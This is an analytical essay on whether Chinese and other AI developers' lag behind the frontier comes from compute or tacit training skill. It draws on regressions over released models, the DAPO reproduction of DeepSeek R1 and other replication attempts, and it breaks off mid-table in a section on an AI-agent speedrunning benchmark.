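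These figures show how hard it is to subtract the effect of chips. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in all and MiniMax $141 million, over slightly different periods. OpenAI therefore spent about 35 times as much overall, about 15 times as much on final runs and about 41 times as much on everything else. An analyst who subtracts only the gap in final runs will probably attribute to skill the part of the lag that comes from MiniMax running fewer experiments. Subtracting the whole 35-fold gap avoids that error, but also removes any skill that OpenAI acquired through its experiments. If the frontier grows tenfold a year, using 35 instead of 15 changes the estimate by about four and a half months.

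Denain and Wu also considered whether followers can skip experiments by learning from the leader. If they can, they should devote a larger share of their computing to final runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Zhipu AI's doesn't. Because the data cover three companies and have wide error margins, Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion. A follower's heavy spending on experiments looks the same whether the company is acquiring tacit skill, rediscovering a rival's secrets or trying new ideas of its own.

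Skilled people also move to companies with more chips. Epoch AI argues that the companies with the most compute probably have the best researchers too, because they can pay more and often hire from rivals. Some move the other way, as when OpenAI researchers left for the French company Mistral. But as long as companies with more chips tend to have more skilled staff, a statistical comparison across companies will attribute some of the staff's contribution to chips. Adding headcount to the comparison wouldn't solve this, since headcount doesn't measure how many large training runs the staff have worked on.

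Distillation can substitute for skill because it gives a follower the benefit of the leader's judgement about data and rewards. A large skill deficit may then have little effect on the follower's lag until it loses access to the leader's model or tries to surpass it. A short lag that is attributed to distillation therefore doesn't show that skill is unimportant.

Data is the hardest cause to separate from skill, because much of its quality comes from decisions about what to filter, mix and generate. Epoch AI suspects that most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress is improvement in data. If two companies start with the same web pages and one selects from them better, an analyst can record the difference as better data or as greater skill. If the analyst counts it as data and looks for skill only in what remains, skill will look small because of how it was defined.

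### What economists learned from residuals

Economists met this problem when they tried to explain why countries grow richer. In growth accounting, they measure how fast output grew and subtract the contributions of capital and labour, and what remains is the residual. Moses Abramovitz did this for the United States in 1956 and found that the measured inputs explained only 10% of the growth in output per person over about eighty years. Robert Solow soon reached a similar result with a formal model in which the residual measured technical change. Economists often call it the Solow residual. Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, quotes Abramovitz, who called the residual "a measure of our ignorance", and recalls that the pioneers were embarrassed by how large it was.

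Estimates of AI progress use the same procedure. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress, so they attribute to algorithms any rise in capability that compute doesn't explain. A skill deficit calculated from the lag formula is the same kind of residual, for one company relative to another.

Abramovitz (1993), in *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, called the early residual a "grab-bag" because it contained education, on-the-job training, research, economies of scale and the movement of workers into more productive jobs, as well as technology. Better measurement can reduce such a residual. By estimating several of the missing causes, Edward Denison cut it from 83% to 44% of the growth in American labour productivity between 1929 and 1982. Measuring data quality and staff experience might shrink an AI developer's skill residual in the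 same way, though not necessarily by as much.

Abramovitz's deeper objection was that contributions can't validly be added up even if the list of causes is complete, because the sum assumes that the causes operate independently. In the United States from 1855 to 1890, for example, labour productivity grew by 1.06% a year and capital per hour of work by 1.54%. Since owners of capital received about 45% of income, the standard method attributes 0.70 percentage points of productivity growth to capital and leaves only 0.36 for everything else. Taken literally, these figures imply that technology hardly mattered in the age of railways and steam power. Abramovitz thought it had mattered a great deal but could be used only with far more machinery and track, so the standard method counts its effect as investment. As evidence, he noted that capital's share of income rose by 41% over the century, although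 a rapid accumulation of capital with unchanged technology should have reduced it.

In AI, the residual will overstate tacit skill if it also includes secrets, talent and measurement errors. It will understate tacit skill if that skill helps mainly in very large training runs, because the analyst will already have credited its effect to chips.

### What a study would need to isolate tacit skill

A convincing study would have to observe a change or difference in training skill while other factors, such as chips, data and talent, stayed the same.

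- The same test and the same dating rule apply to every developer.
- The measure of skill comes from somewhere other than the result. The number of large runs that a team's members have completed would do. Calling a team skilled because its model was good would be circular.
- Chips, data and access to rivals' models stay the same. "Chips" includes those used for experiments, and the data should be the raw material, since selecting and cleaning it is part of the skill.
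- Both sides have the same documents and code. If a team with the leader's full recipe still needs more time or compute than the leader's own engineers would, the difference can't be withheld knowledge.
- The people are of similar general ability and differ in experience. Hiring a famous researcher changes both at once.
- The reason for the difference is unrelated to the company's prospects. Experienced engineers may choose companies that are about to improve anyway, or arrive together with a large order of chips.
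- The measurement covers the scale of interest and a suitable length of time. A test on small models may miss skill that matters only in large runs, while a study lasting several years will include the new chips that early success helped to buy.

A study that met all of these conditions would still measure the value of skill at only one level of compute. To measure how skill and compute interact, a researcher would need four otherwise similar teams: one with few chips and little experience, one with more chips, one with more experience, and one with both. In the invented example, experience would be worth one month between the two teams with few chips and four months between the two with many.

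## Statistical decompositions of model performance

Nobody has compared matched teams like these, but developers have released hundreds of models of different sizes at different dates. Researchers can use regression on these models to test whether some companies get better results than others from the same compute in the same period. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They call a company's systematic advantage its "secret sauce". Their estimate of this advantage is the closest thing to a published measurement of the skill deficit, though it includes a lot besides skill.

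### The MIT regression

Each model in the study has a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for lucky guesses. Scores can't go above 100%, so Mertens and colleagues convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the score divided by what is left of 100%. A score of 50% becomes 0 and a score of 73% becomes about 1. They then fit this equation:

*log-odds = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual*

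Compute is approximated in the standard way, as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The period effect is the progress that all developers share, measured across three release periods of nine to twelve months. The developer effect, estimated separately for each of ten large companies, is the company's average advantage over small developers at the same compute and in the same period. The residual is the part of an individual model's performance that compute, period and developer don't explain.

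The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.789. To turn a developer effect into an efficiency factor, one asks how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement:

*efficiency factor = 10^(developer effect ÷ β)*

DeepSeek's effect is 0.282. Dividing this by 0.789 gives 0.357, and 10^0.357 is about 2.3, so DeepSeek needs about 2.3 times less compute than a typical small developer to reach the same score. The same calculation for Microsoft, whose effect is 1.407, gives a factor of 60.5.

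### Progress over time and gaps between rivals

Mertens and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the variation in scores among the terms. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% and developer effects 14%, while 47% is unexplained. Among the major developers' models alone, compute explains 45%. Developer effects account for 14% to 34%, depending on which models the analysis includes, and shared progress accounts for no more than 10%.

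In their best-known result, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale. This estimate comes from comparing the best model of the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 log-odds. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, which alone predicts a rise of 2.9. Shared progress adds 0.7, and the difference between the two companies' effects adds 0.3. Effects specific to the two models subtract 1.3, because GPT-4.5 uses compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B does relative to Meta's.

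Compute can account for most progress over time while differences between companies still make up much of the gap between competitors. The 80% to 90% share for compute comes from two models released more than a year and a half apart, with a 5,000-fold difference in compute. Rivals at any one date differ by far less, so that share should not be applied to a lag between them. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and their developer effects differ by 0.52, as those of OpenAI and DeepSeek do, compute contributes 0.79 log-odds to the gap and the developer effect contributes 0.52, or 40% of the total.

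The share of frontier progress attributed to scale also depends on the estimate of β. When Mertens and colleagues fit the equation only to the larger half of the major developers' models, β falls to 0.467. With that value, the 5,000-fold growth in compute predicts a rise of 1.7 log-odds, about two-thirds of the actual rise, whereas the higher estimate of β predicts more than the actual rise.

Below the frontier, methods matter much more. The smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15% used 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start, and shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to the reduction. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), follows the most compute-efficient models at each level of ability and finds a much faster decline, with the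 compute needed falling 16-fold to 60-fold a year. In the MIT regression, shared progress amounts to only 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. The two estimates measure different things, since MIRI's also includes distillation and the advantages of whichever companies and models set the records.

Models from the same company also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a harder mathematics test, the ratio is 186. If the frontier grows tenfold a year, a factor of 41 equals 19 months of growth, which is longer than any lag between countries in Epoch AI's series.

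### From a developer effect to months

OpenAI's developer effect is 0.805 and DeepSeek's is 0.282. The difference, 0.523, divided by 0.789 is 0.663, so OpenAI appears to use compute about 4.6 (10^0.663) times as efficiently as DeepSeek. On a frontier that grows tenfold a year, that advantage equals 0.663 of a year, or about eight months.

The estimated efficiency difference between OpenAI and DeepSeek is eight months, which would explain the whole lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the US government's tests, but the standard error is about 11 months. The standard errors are 0.692 for OpenAI and 0.224 for DeepSeek, and combining them as if they were independent gives 0.727 for the difference, equivalent to those 11 months. The true standard error could be larger or smaller, because the two errors are probably correlated and the published results don't include the covariance. Even so, the data are compatible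 with OpenAI being far more efficient than DeepSeek or somewhat less efficient.

OpenAI's standard error is probably so large because its models are much bigger than those of the small developers in the baseline. If a company's models use 1,000 times the baseline's compute, lowering β by 0.1 raises its developer effect by 0.3, which is worth more than four months.

Changing the sample changes the estimates just as much. The table converts the study's coefficients in the same way for each group of models in the study.

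| Models included | β | OpenAI's efficiency relative to DeepSeek | DeepSeek's efficiency relative to Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | 4.6× | 0.5× |
| 122 from major developers | 0.885 | 1.9× | 1.0× |
| Larger half of those 122 | 0.467 | 4.2× | 7.4× |
| Smaller half of those 122 | 1.096 | no OpenAI models | 1.8× |

Meta's estimated efficiency is twice DeepSeek's in the full sample and equal to it among major developers, but DeepSeek is ahead in both halves of the major-developer group. Because the ranking reverses when the sample changes, we can't tell from these estimates which developer has more skill.

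Converting the advantage to months adds more uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and efficiency twofold to sixfold. Together, these rates imply that effective compute at the frontier grows 10-fold to 30-fold a year. At 30-fold, OpenAI's 4.6-fold advantage equals a lead of 5.4 months.

### Uncertain compute figures

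OpenAI does not publish the size of its models. For 16 models, including large proprietary ones, Mertens and colleagues took estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they call the only available source and consider very uncertain. An error in these estimates directly biases the developer effect. If OpenAI used half as much compute as the website estimates, the regression would understate its efficiency by a factor of two.

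In a repeat analysis without those 16 models, scale remained the largest contributor to frontier progress. DeepSeek V3 became the best model, and the company contribution changed from +0.3 to -0.3 because the comparison was now between DeepSeek and Meta. The reported components for this version add up to 1.2 log-odds, but the stated total is 2.5 and the two scores imply 1.8, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

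The compute figure for DeepSeek's own V3 seems to be wrong by a larger amount. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion process each token. Mertens and colleagues list its training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the formula only if all 671 billion are counted. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. The figure from Mertens and colleagues is about 16 times higher, which equals more than 14 months of growth in frontier compute at a rate of tenfold a year.

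Nobody can simply multiply DeepSeek's factor by 16, because its developer effect averages over several models and OpenAI's figures may contain the same mistake. But measured lags also suggest an error. If OpenAI had ten times DeepSeek's compute and used it 4.6 times more efficiently, DeepSeek would be about 20 months behind, whereas published lags for its models are well under a year.

The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data do not cover the compute models use while answering. Including them made frontier progress less dependent on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. The omission matters because Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute. Large-scale reinforcement learning was still new to most companies when the sample ended in March 2025,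 so they might have differed most in their practical skill at it.

### What a developer effect contains

Mertens and colleagues give fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence as examples of what could make up a company's secret sauce. Only engineering excellence clearly involves tacit skill, and even that depends partly on written code and withheld recipes. The developer effect includes all of these factors and cannot be divided among them.

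Microsoft's factor of 60.5 makes it almost six times more efficient than OpenAI, but few people would conclude that its engineers were six times better at training models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models heavily on synthetic text, and Epoch AI cites them as an example of how generated data can save compute. The compute formula also counts only a model's own parameters and tokens. When a company trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, the formula therefore omits the compute used for the larger model, and the saving appears as the company's efficiency.

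An older case shows how hard it is to separate the effects of data and skill, even when descriptions of the models are published. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matches two open model families from 2023 on a test of common sense while using about a tenth of the compute. No method in DeepMind's paper obviously explains the difference. The other participant replies that Gopher's training data included 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the open models had, but concedes that unpublished methods or better-tuned settings could also be responsible. A regression would attribute the same factor of ten to DeepMind whichever explanation is right.

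The baseline is also ambiguous because most of the models come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where 770 entries derive from 211 base models. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Meta's Llama is counted as a small developer but inherits Meta's pretraining and the skill behind it. So the developer effects do not measure the gap between large companies and teams that trained their own models badly from scratch.

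A developer effect is at best an upper bound on how much stable tacit skill contributes to performance, and only if none of the other factors it captures puts the company at a disadvantage. Suppose OpenAI's engineers are much more skilled than DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek gains from training on OpenAI's outputs. The difference between their developer effects equals OpenAI's advantage in skill, secrets and data minus DeepSeek's gain from distillation, so the skill gap could be larger than the measured difference.

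The regression also gives each company one effect for the whole period, so it captures only stable differences between companies. If a company hires an experienced team halfway through and its later models improve by 0.4 log-odds, its developer effect rises by about 0.2, leaving residuals of about -0.2 for the earlier models and +0.2 for the later ones. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that changes in a company's methods end up in the residual, and say they have too few models to estimate how developer effects change over time. If every company learns at the same rate, the improvement goes into the period effect instead. Hugging Face expects a team's skill to grow with every training run. If it does, the developer effect would miss much of the skill it is supposed to measure.

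Skill can also affect the compute term. The ninefold correction to estimates of software progress comes from Whitfill's (2025) *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Whitfill argues that companies choose how much compute to use after learning from small experiments how good their methods are. If they give their best methods the largest runs, a regression attributes part of the methods' benefit to compute. If a good method instead lets a company win with a smaller run, the error goes the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year is estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data is 0.5, and as 93% when it is −0.5.

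Developer effects remove the part of this bias caused by permanent differences between companies, but not the part caused by decisions about individual models. Knowing when a method is ready for a large run is one of the clearest examples of tacit training skill. A team with this skill will have its best ideas in its biggest models, and the regression will attribute much of that success to scale.

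Newer statistical methods have the same limitation. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives each family of models its own hidden terms for differences in architecture and training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of models to estimate the highest scores that developers can usually reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. A company's distance below that boundary would be a good measure of the combined effect of everything except pretraining compute, but it would not separate skill from data, distillation and secrets.

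### Copying and catching up

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* tries to separate these influences by argument instead of regression. It describes a company with a tenth of the leader's compute and considers three ways to compensate: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods and training on the leader's outputs. Each shortens the lag only if it helps that company more than it helps the leader.

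Epoch AI doubts that invention helps followers catch up. A failed gamble costs less when the training run is small, but richer companies can test more ideas, and Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Copying is slow, and it helps leaders as well as followers. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving its models in the meantime. As a rough guide to how much firms benefit from each other's research, Epoch AI cites an estimate from economics that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%.

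The estimated gain from distillation, the third route, is also below tenfold. Epoch AI concludes that the three routes together probably cannot make up for a tenfold compute gap, though a breakthrough could change this.

The argument does not include tacit skill as a separate cause, but it implies a limit on how much of the lag skill can explain. In the lag formula, missing skill cannot explain the whole lag if the gain from distillation and copying is smaller than the compute gap. For a tenfold compute gap and the average Chinese lag of seven months, a threefold gain leaves less than one month for missing skill to explain, and a fivefold gain leaves 3.4 months. These remaining months also include the effects of secrets, data and talent, and the figures depend on Epoch AI's guess about distillation.

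Rankings based on users' votes offer some evidence on how quickly developers catch up. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used data from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, with separate ratings for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each new release, they compared the developer's improvement in a category with its previous gap to the best rival. A gap ten points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for ten of the 12 developers with enough releases to test.

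Some catching up of this kind happens by chance, because a model that scores unusually badly tends to be followed by one that scores closer to normal. Raman and colleagues checked for this and found that noise alone did not explain the pattern. In the overall ranking, the distance from the leader also shrank between July 2024 and September 2026, by 53% for the tenth-ranked model and by 66% for the fiftieth.

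This weakens the case for a regression that gives each company one permanent effect, since it suggests that many of the differences between companies are temporary. But in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, performance was above what the developer's overall strength would predict in every quarter, or below it in every quarter. A lasting weakness in one category could come from missing know-how, but also from a company's priorities or its data.

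Raman and colleagues do not claim to explain why the gap narrowed. Developers may have learned by practice, copied each other, bought more chips or tuned their models to what voters like. The results are also in rating points, and a follower can get closer in points while staying just as many months behind if the leader's rating is rising more slowly than before.

### Whether know-how is worth more at larger scale

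The MIT regression assumes that a company's efficiency factor is the same for small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against this in their experiments with the LSTM and the Transformer, and they also tried to estimate how much of the field's progress depends on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By extrapolating from their small experiments and adding estimates from other research, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement.

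Two changes make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer contributed 352-fold, and correcting how developers divide compute between model size and data contributed 3.7-fold. All the other changes they included contributed just 2.6-fold combined. For models trained with about 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, total progress might have been only 20-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same comparison using an earlier version of their figures. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold with growing compute but only 155-fold for a developer that stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

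If practical skill, like the Transformer, brings larger gains at larger scale, a company's skill deficit will grow with the size of its training runs, and its engineers may not notice the deficit until they scale up. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation that matters only at scale can look modest in small trials, so a company short of compute may fail to recognise its value.

There is also evidence against assuming that skill gives a larger advantage at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one without several later improvements, and found almost the same advantage at every size they tested. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) likewise reports that constant gains are more common than growing ones, although the gain from its best method does grow with scale, reaching a 1.55-fold saving at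 10^20 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues tested whether β had changed between periods, since a rise would suggest that newer methods work better with more compute. It appeared to rise by 0.13 and then 0.16, but the standard errors were larger than the increases, so the data can neither confirm the effect nor rule it out.

The extrapolation is also long. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that better-tuned settings could shrink some of the differences they attribute to methods. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, an older training procedure, was much worse for Transformers than its successor, but later work found only a small difference when the settings were right. Part of the apparent gap came from inexperience with using the older method. Any comparison between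 companies can have the same problem, because a team that tunes a published method badly will seem to have a worse method.

### What additional data could separate

The clearest success so far in dividing an efficiency gain among its causes is an experiment by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using combinations of seven published model recipes and seven public datasets, all from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. At one level of compute they trained all 49 combinations, and simply adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two hardly interacted.

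The approach can separate the effects of recipes and data because it pairs every recipe with every dataset. In industry, developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek each use their own engineers and their own data, so a regression on released models cannot separate the effect of the engineers from that of the data. Patel and Han also doubt that their result carries over to the frontier, where careful data selection may matter less and recipes may matter mainly because they keep very large runs stable. Much of the tacit skill that Hugging Face describes would also be useful for keeping runs stable.

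Companies could still provide measurements that would make a regression on released models more informative. For data quality, an outside evaluator could train the same small model on a sample of each company's text and record how much compute the text saved. For distillation, companies could report how many training tokens came from a stronger model, and which one. The compute figures would have to count active parameters and include experiments and failed runs. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish, among other things, how they divide research spending between staff, data and experimental compute. This would help account for the experiments and failed runs, but it would not measure anyone's experience.

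Experience needs its own variable, such as a count of the team's earlier large runs. The expanded regression would be:

*log-odds = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + data quality + distillation + experience + period effect + developer effect + residual*

Because the equation still includes a fixed effect for each developer, the experience coefficient would depend on changes within companies, such as the arrival or departure of a team. Adding the product of experience and compute would test whether skill matters more in larger runs. A new team may also bring a rival's secret methods, and the experience coefficient would include their effect unless the regression also controlled for which methods the company already knew.

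Even with these variables, the sample might be too small. If missing skill causes half of a seven-month lag, detecting that effect of three and a half months with reasonable confidence requires a standard error of about 1.75 months. The standard error in the MIT comparison of OpenAI and DeepSeek was 11 months. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of models, reaching 1.75 months would take about 40 times as many models. Adding models from the same few companies would reduce the error more slowly, because one team's successive models share the same people, data and code. Within a company, experience, compute and data also usually grow together, so the most useful observations would be the rare ones in which experienced people joined or left while the chips and data stayed the same.

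## Attempts to reproduce published training results

A reproduction attempt is a much narrower comparison than a regression on released models. One team publishes a recipe, and a second team follows it with a similar starting model and similar data and compute. Researchers can then measure how far the second team falls short and how long it takes to close the gap.

If a reproduction falls short of the published result despite matching inputs and equally able researchers, the second team must have lacked knowledge that the first team withheld or that nobody had put into words. Because some of it may have been withheld, the shortfall is an upper limit on the difference in tacit skill between the two teams. It doesn't measure how much tacit skill the task requires, because two equally experienced teams could both succeed where a beginner with the same recipe would fail.

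### ByteDance's attempt to match DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model R1. In a side experiment, it had applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The resulting model scored 47% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reproduce this result with the same Qwen model and the algorithm DeepSeek had published. The team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, had plenty of engineering experience, but its first run scored only 30%, about five problems fewer than DeepSeek's.

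The algorithm is called GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in ByteDance's runs, and a program marks each one as right (+1) or wrong (−1). Each answer then gets an advantage:

*advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. A right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in right answers more probable and those in wrong answers less probable. A setting called the clip ratio limits how much each update changes these probabilities. At the usual value of 0.2, an update stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%.

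Yu and colleagues made five changes, one after another, and measured the score after each.

| Change | Problem it addressed | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning lost marks for being long | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clip limit | Answers to a question became nearly identical | 38 | 2 |
| Add a gradual penalty for excessive length | A sudden penalty gave a noisy signal | 41 | 3 |
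| Give every token equal weight | Tokens in long answers counted for too little | 42 | 1 |
| Drop questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong | Such questions teach the model nothing | 50 | 8 |

The last change was to keep drawing new questions until the batch contained only those with a mixture of right and wrong answers. If all 16 answers to a question are right, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. This happens with more questions as the model improves, so a growing part of each batch is wasted. The team also raised the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, a token whose probability is 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in an update, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, so unusual lines of reasoning hardly ever become more likely. The higher limit let their probabilities rise further in each update.

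The gain credited to each change depends on the order in which the team made the changes, and the same would be true of dividing a developer's lag between chips and skill. The fourth change added only one point, but the team kept it because it made training more stable. The final score was 50%, compared with DeepSeek's 47%, and took half as many training steps. The paper is dated 17 March 2025, eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1.

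### What DeepSeek had left out

Most of the missing knowledge could be written down, so it was not tacit in the strict sense. Each fix fits on one line of a table, and the team published its code and data. Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details from its paper. In May 2025, Zhang, Deng and colleagues likewise noted in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of reproduction attempts, that DeepSeek had not released its training data or reinforcement learning settings.

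The revised version of DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later supplied many of those settings, including the learning rate, the batch size, the number of answers per question and the points at which the team changed the length limit. It also gives a clip ratio of 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning and says that this setting "plays a crucial role". A lower value cuts off the learning signal for many tokens, and a higher one can make training unstable. With a ratio of 10, the token at 0.01 could rise to 0.11 in one update. DeepSeek had apparently met the problem that ByteDance solved with its higher clip limit, and solved it with a single configuration setting. The paper doesn't give the clip ratio for the Qwen experiment, so this setting may not explain the 47%.

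A peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, almost eight months after the first version. Until then, DeepSeek had withheld the settings missing from the first version. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

Tacit skill probably did play a part in finding the fixes. Engineers can't tell from a score of 30% what went wrong. Yu and colleagues describe watching several measurements during a run, including the length of the answers and the entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The model keeps giving the same answer if entropy is too low and produces gibberish if it is too high. The reward on training questions, the most obvious measurement, often had little to do with accuracy on new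 ones. The team also admits that carefully reasoned changes frequently had unexpected results.

The 17-point shortfall mostly reflects what DeepSeek didn't publish, while the eight weeks show how quickly one experienced team could work that out, assuming the team started when R1 came out. A team with less practice might have begun with the same shortfall and needed a year. Yu and colleagues cite seven other papers that report similar difficulties.

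DeepSeek kept its training questions secret, so ByteDance's team collected 17,000 of its own and rewrote them to have whole-number answers, which a program can mark reliably. Worse data could account for some of the initial shortfall, but the five changes were enough to close the gap.

ByteDance's team also matched only the smaller of DeepSeek's experiments. When DeepSeek applied pure reinforcement learning to its own much larger base model, the score on the same test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The ByteDance experiment did not test whether the team could have reproduced that result too.

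### Other attempts on R1

Hugging Face started the open project Open-R1 within days of R1's release. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes the project's plan to first train small models on R1's worked solutions, then repeat the pure reinforcement learning, and finally rebuild the full sequence of steps behind R1. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* reports that after a week the team could reproduce DeepSeek's published scores on a mathematics benchmark. This showed only that the team's tests gave the same results as DeepSeek's, which any reproduction has to establish before it can measure a shortfall.

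The project's repository, Hugging Face's *open r1* (2025), later reported that models trained on its dataset matched DeepSeek's distilled ones. This was the first and easiest stage, because training on R1's outputs passes on much of what its developers knew. The second stage, reinforcement learning on a base model, is a better test of training skill. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* credits another project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, with the first thorough replication of this stage. Yu and colleagues also list Open-Reasoner-Zero among the projects that ran into difficulties.

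### Reproducing a result without a recipe

OpenAI revealed far less about its first reasoning model, o1, than DeepSeek did about R1. Its rivals therefore had no recipe to follow, though they knew the approach worked and could study the model's behaviour. R1 still matched several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months, and Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Epoch AI speculates that o1 took about ten times as much training compute as R1. If that is right, a shortage of chips didn't stop DeepSeek from getting close to o1.

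The shortest reproduction time anyone has suggested comes from an Epoch AI author, who heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and found this plausible. It is unclear from this rumour what Anthropic had built. A prototype that shows the right behaviour on mathematics problems takes much less work than a model ready for customers, and Anthropic may already have been working on similar ideas.

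Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek had a recipe, so if the story is true, access to one can't explain the difference between two weeks and four months. The difference could come from Anthropic's larger supply of chips, its staff's experience or a looser definition of success. The starting date is also doubtful, because OpenAI had early reasoning work ten months before it announced o1. A rival that needed four months after the announcement was therefore about 14 months behind OpenAI's first internal results.

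AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Before DeepMind published a full description, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold for the same task, knowing only the general design of AlphaFold 2's architecture. The team didn't know its exact structure, the quantity it was trained to minimise or the training methods. They published on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's paper and about seven months after AlphaFold 2 became known. By Epoch AI's reading of a chart, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 on a standard measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2.

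Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much compute, 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹. The ten-point shortfall therefore reflects both less compute and missing knowledge, and nobody has measured how much doubling the compute would have helped. The case shows that a capable team with a rough outline can get most of the way to a published result in seven months.

Reproduction took longer in an older case that required a very large training run. OpenAI described GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Two years later, Meta released OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to match it, and published its engineers' logbook. Meta counted at least 35 manual restarts in about two months of training, as chips failed and engineers intervened to keep the run stable. A published recipe would include little of that work. In a 2022 study of the models that followed GPT-3, Ben Cottier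 concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle, followed by engineering expertise. The two-year gap is a poor estimate of how long Meta needed to learn, because it includes the time before Meta decided to try.

### Whether fuller documents help

If missing documentation causes most of the shortfall, better documentation should remove most of it. Some developers now publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Epoch AI notes that Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using six times fewer training tokens, though with some help from distillation. But Ai2 wrote the documentation itself, so its result doesn't show what an outsider could do with that documentation.

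Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) varied the documents directly in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, using AI agents as the second team. They used a contest in which volunteers train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, the volunteers cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. For each of 19 records, an agent received the code for the previous record and tried to match the new time. If the record had fallen from ten minutes to eight, an agent that reached nine had recovered 50% of the improvement.

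Some agents got no further help. Others got pseudocode (an outline of the program in structured steps), a plain-language description, a short paper explaining the change, or a combination of these. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the best models tested. The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's attempts.

| Documents | Improvement recovered |
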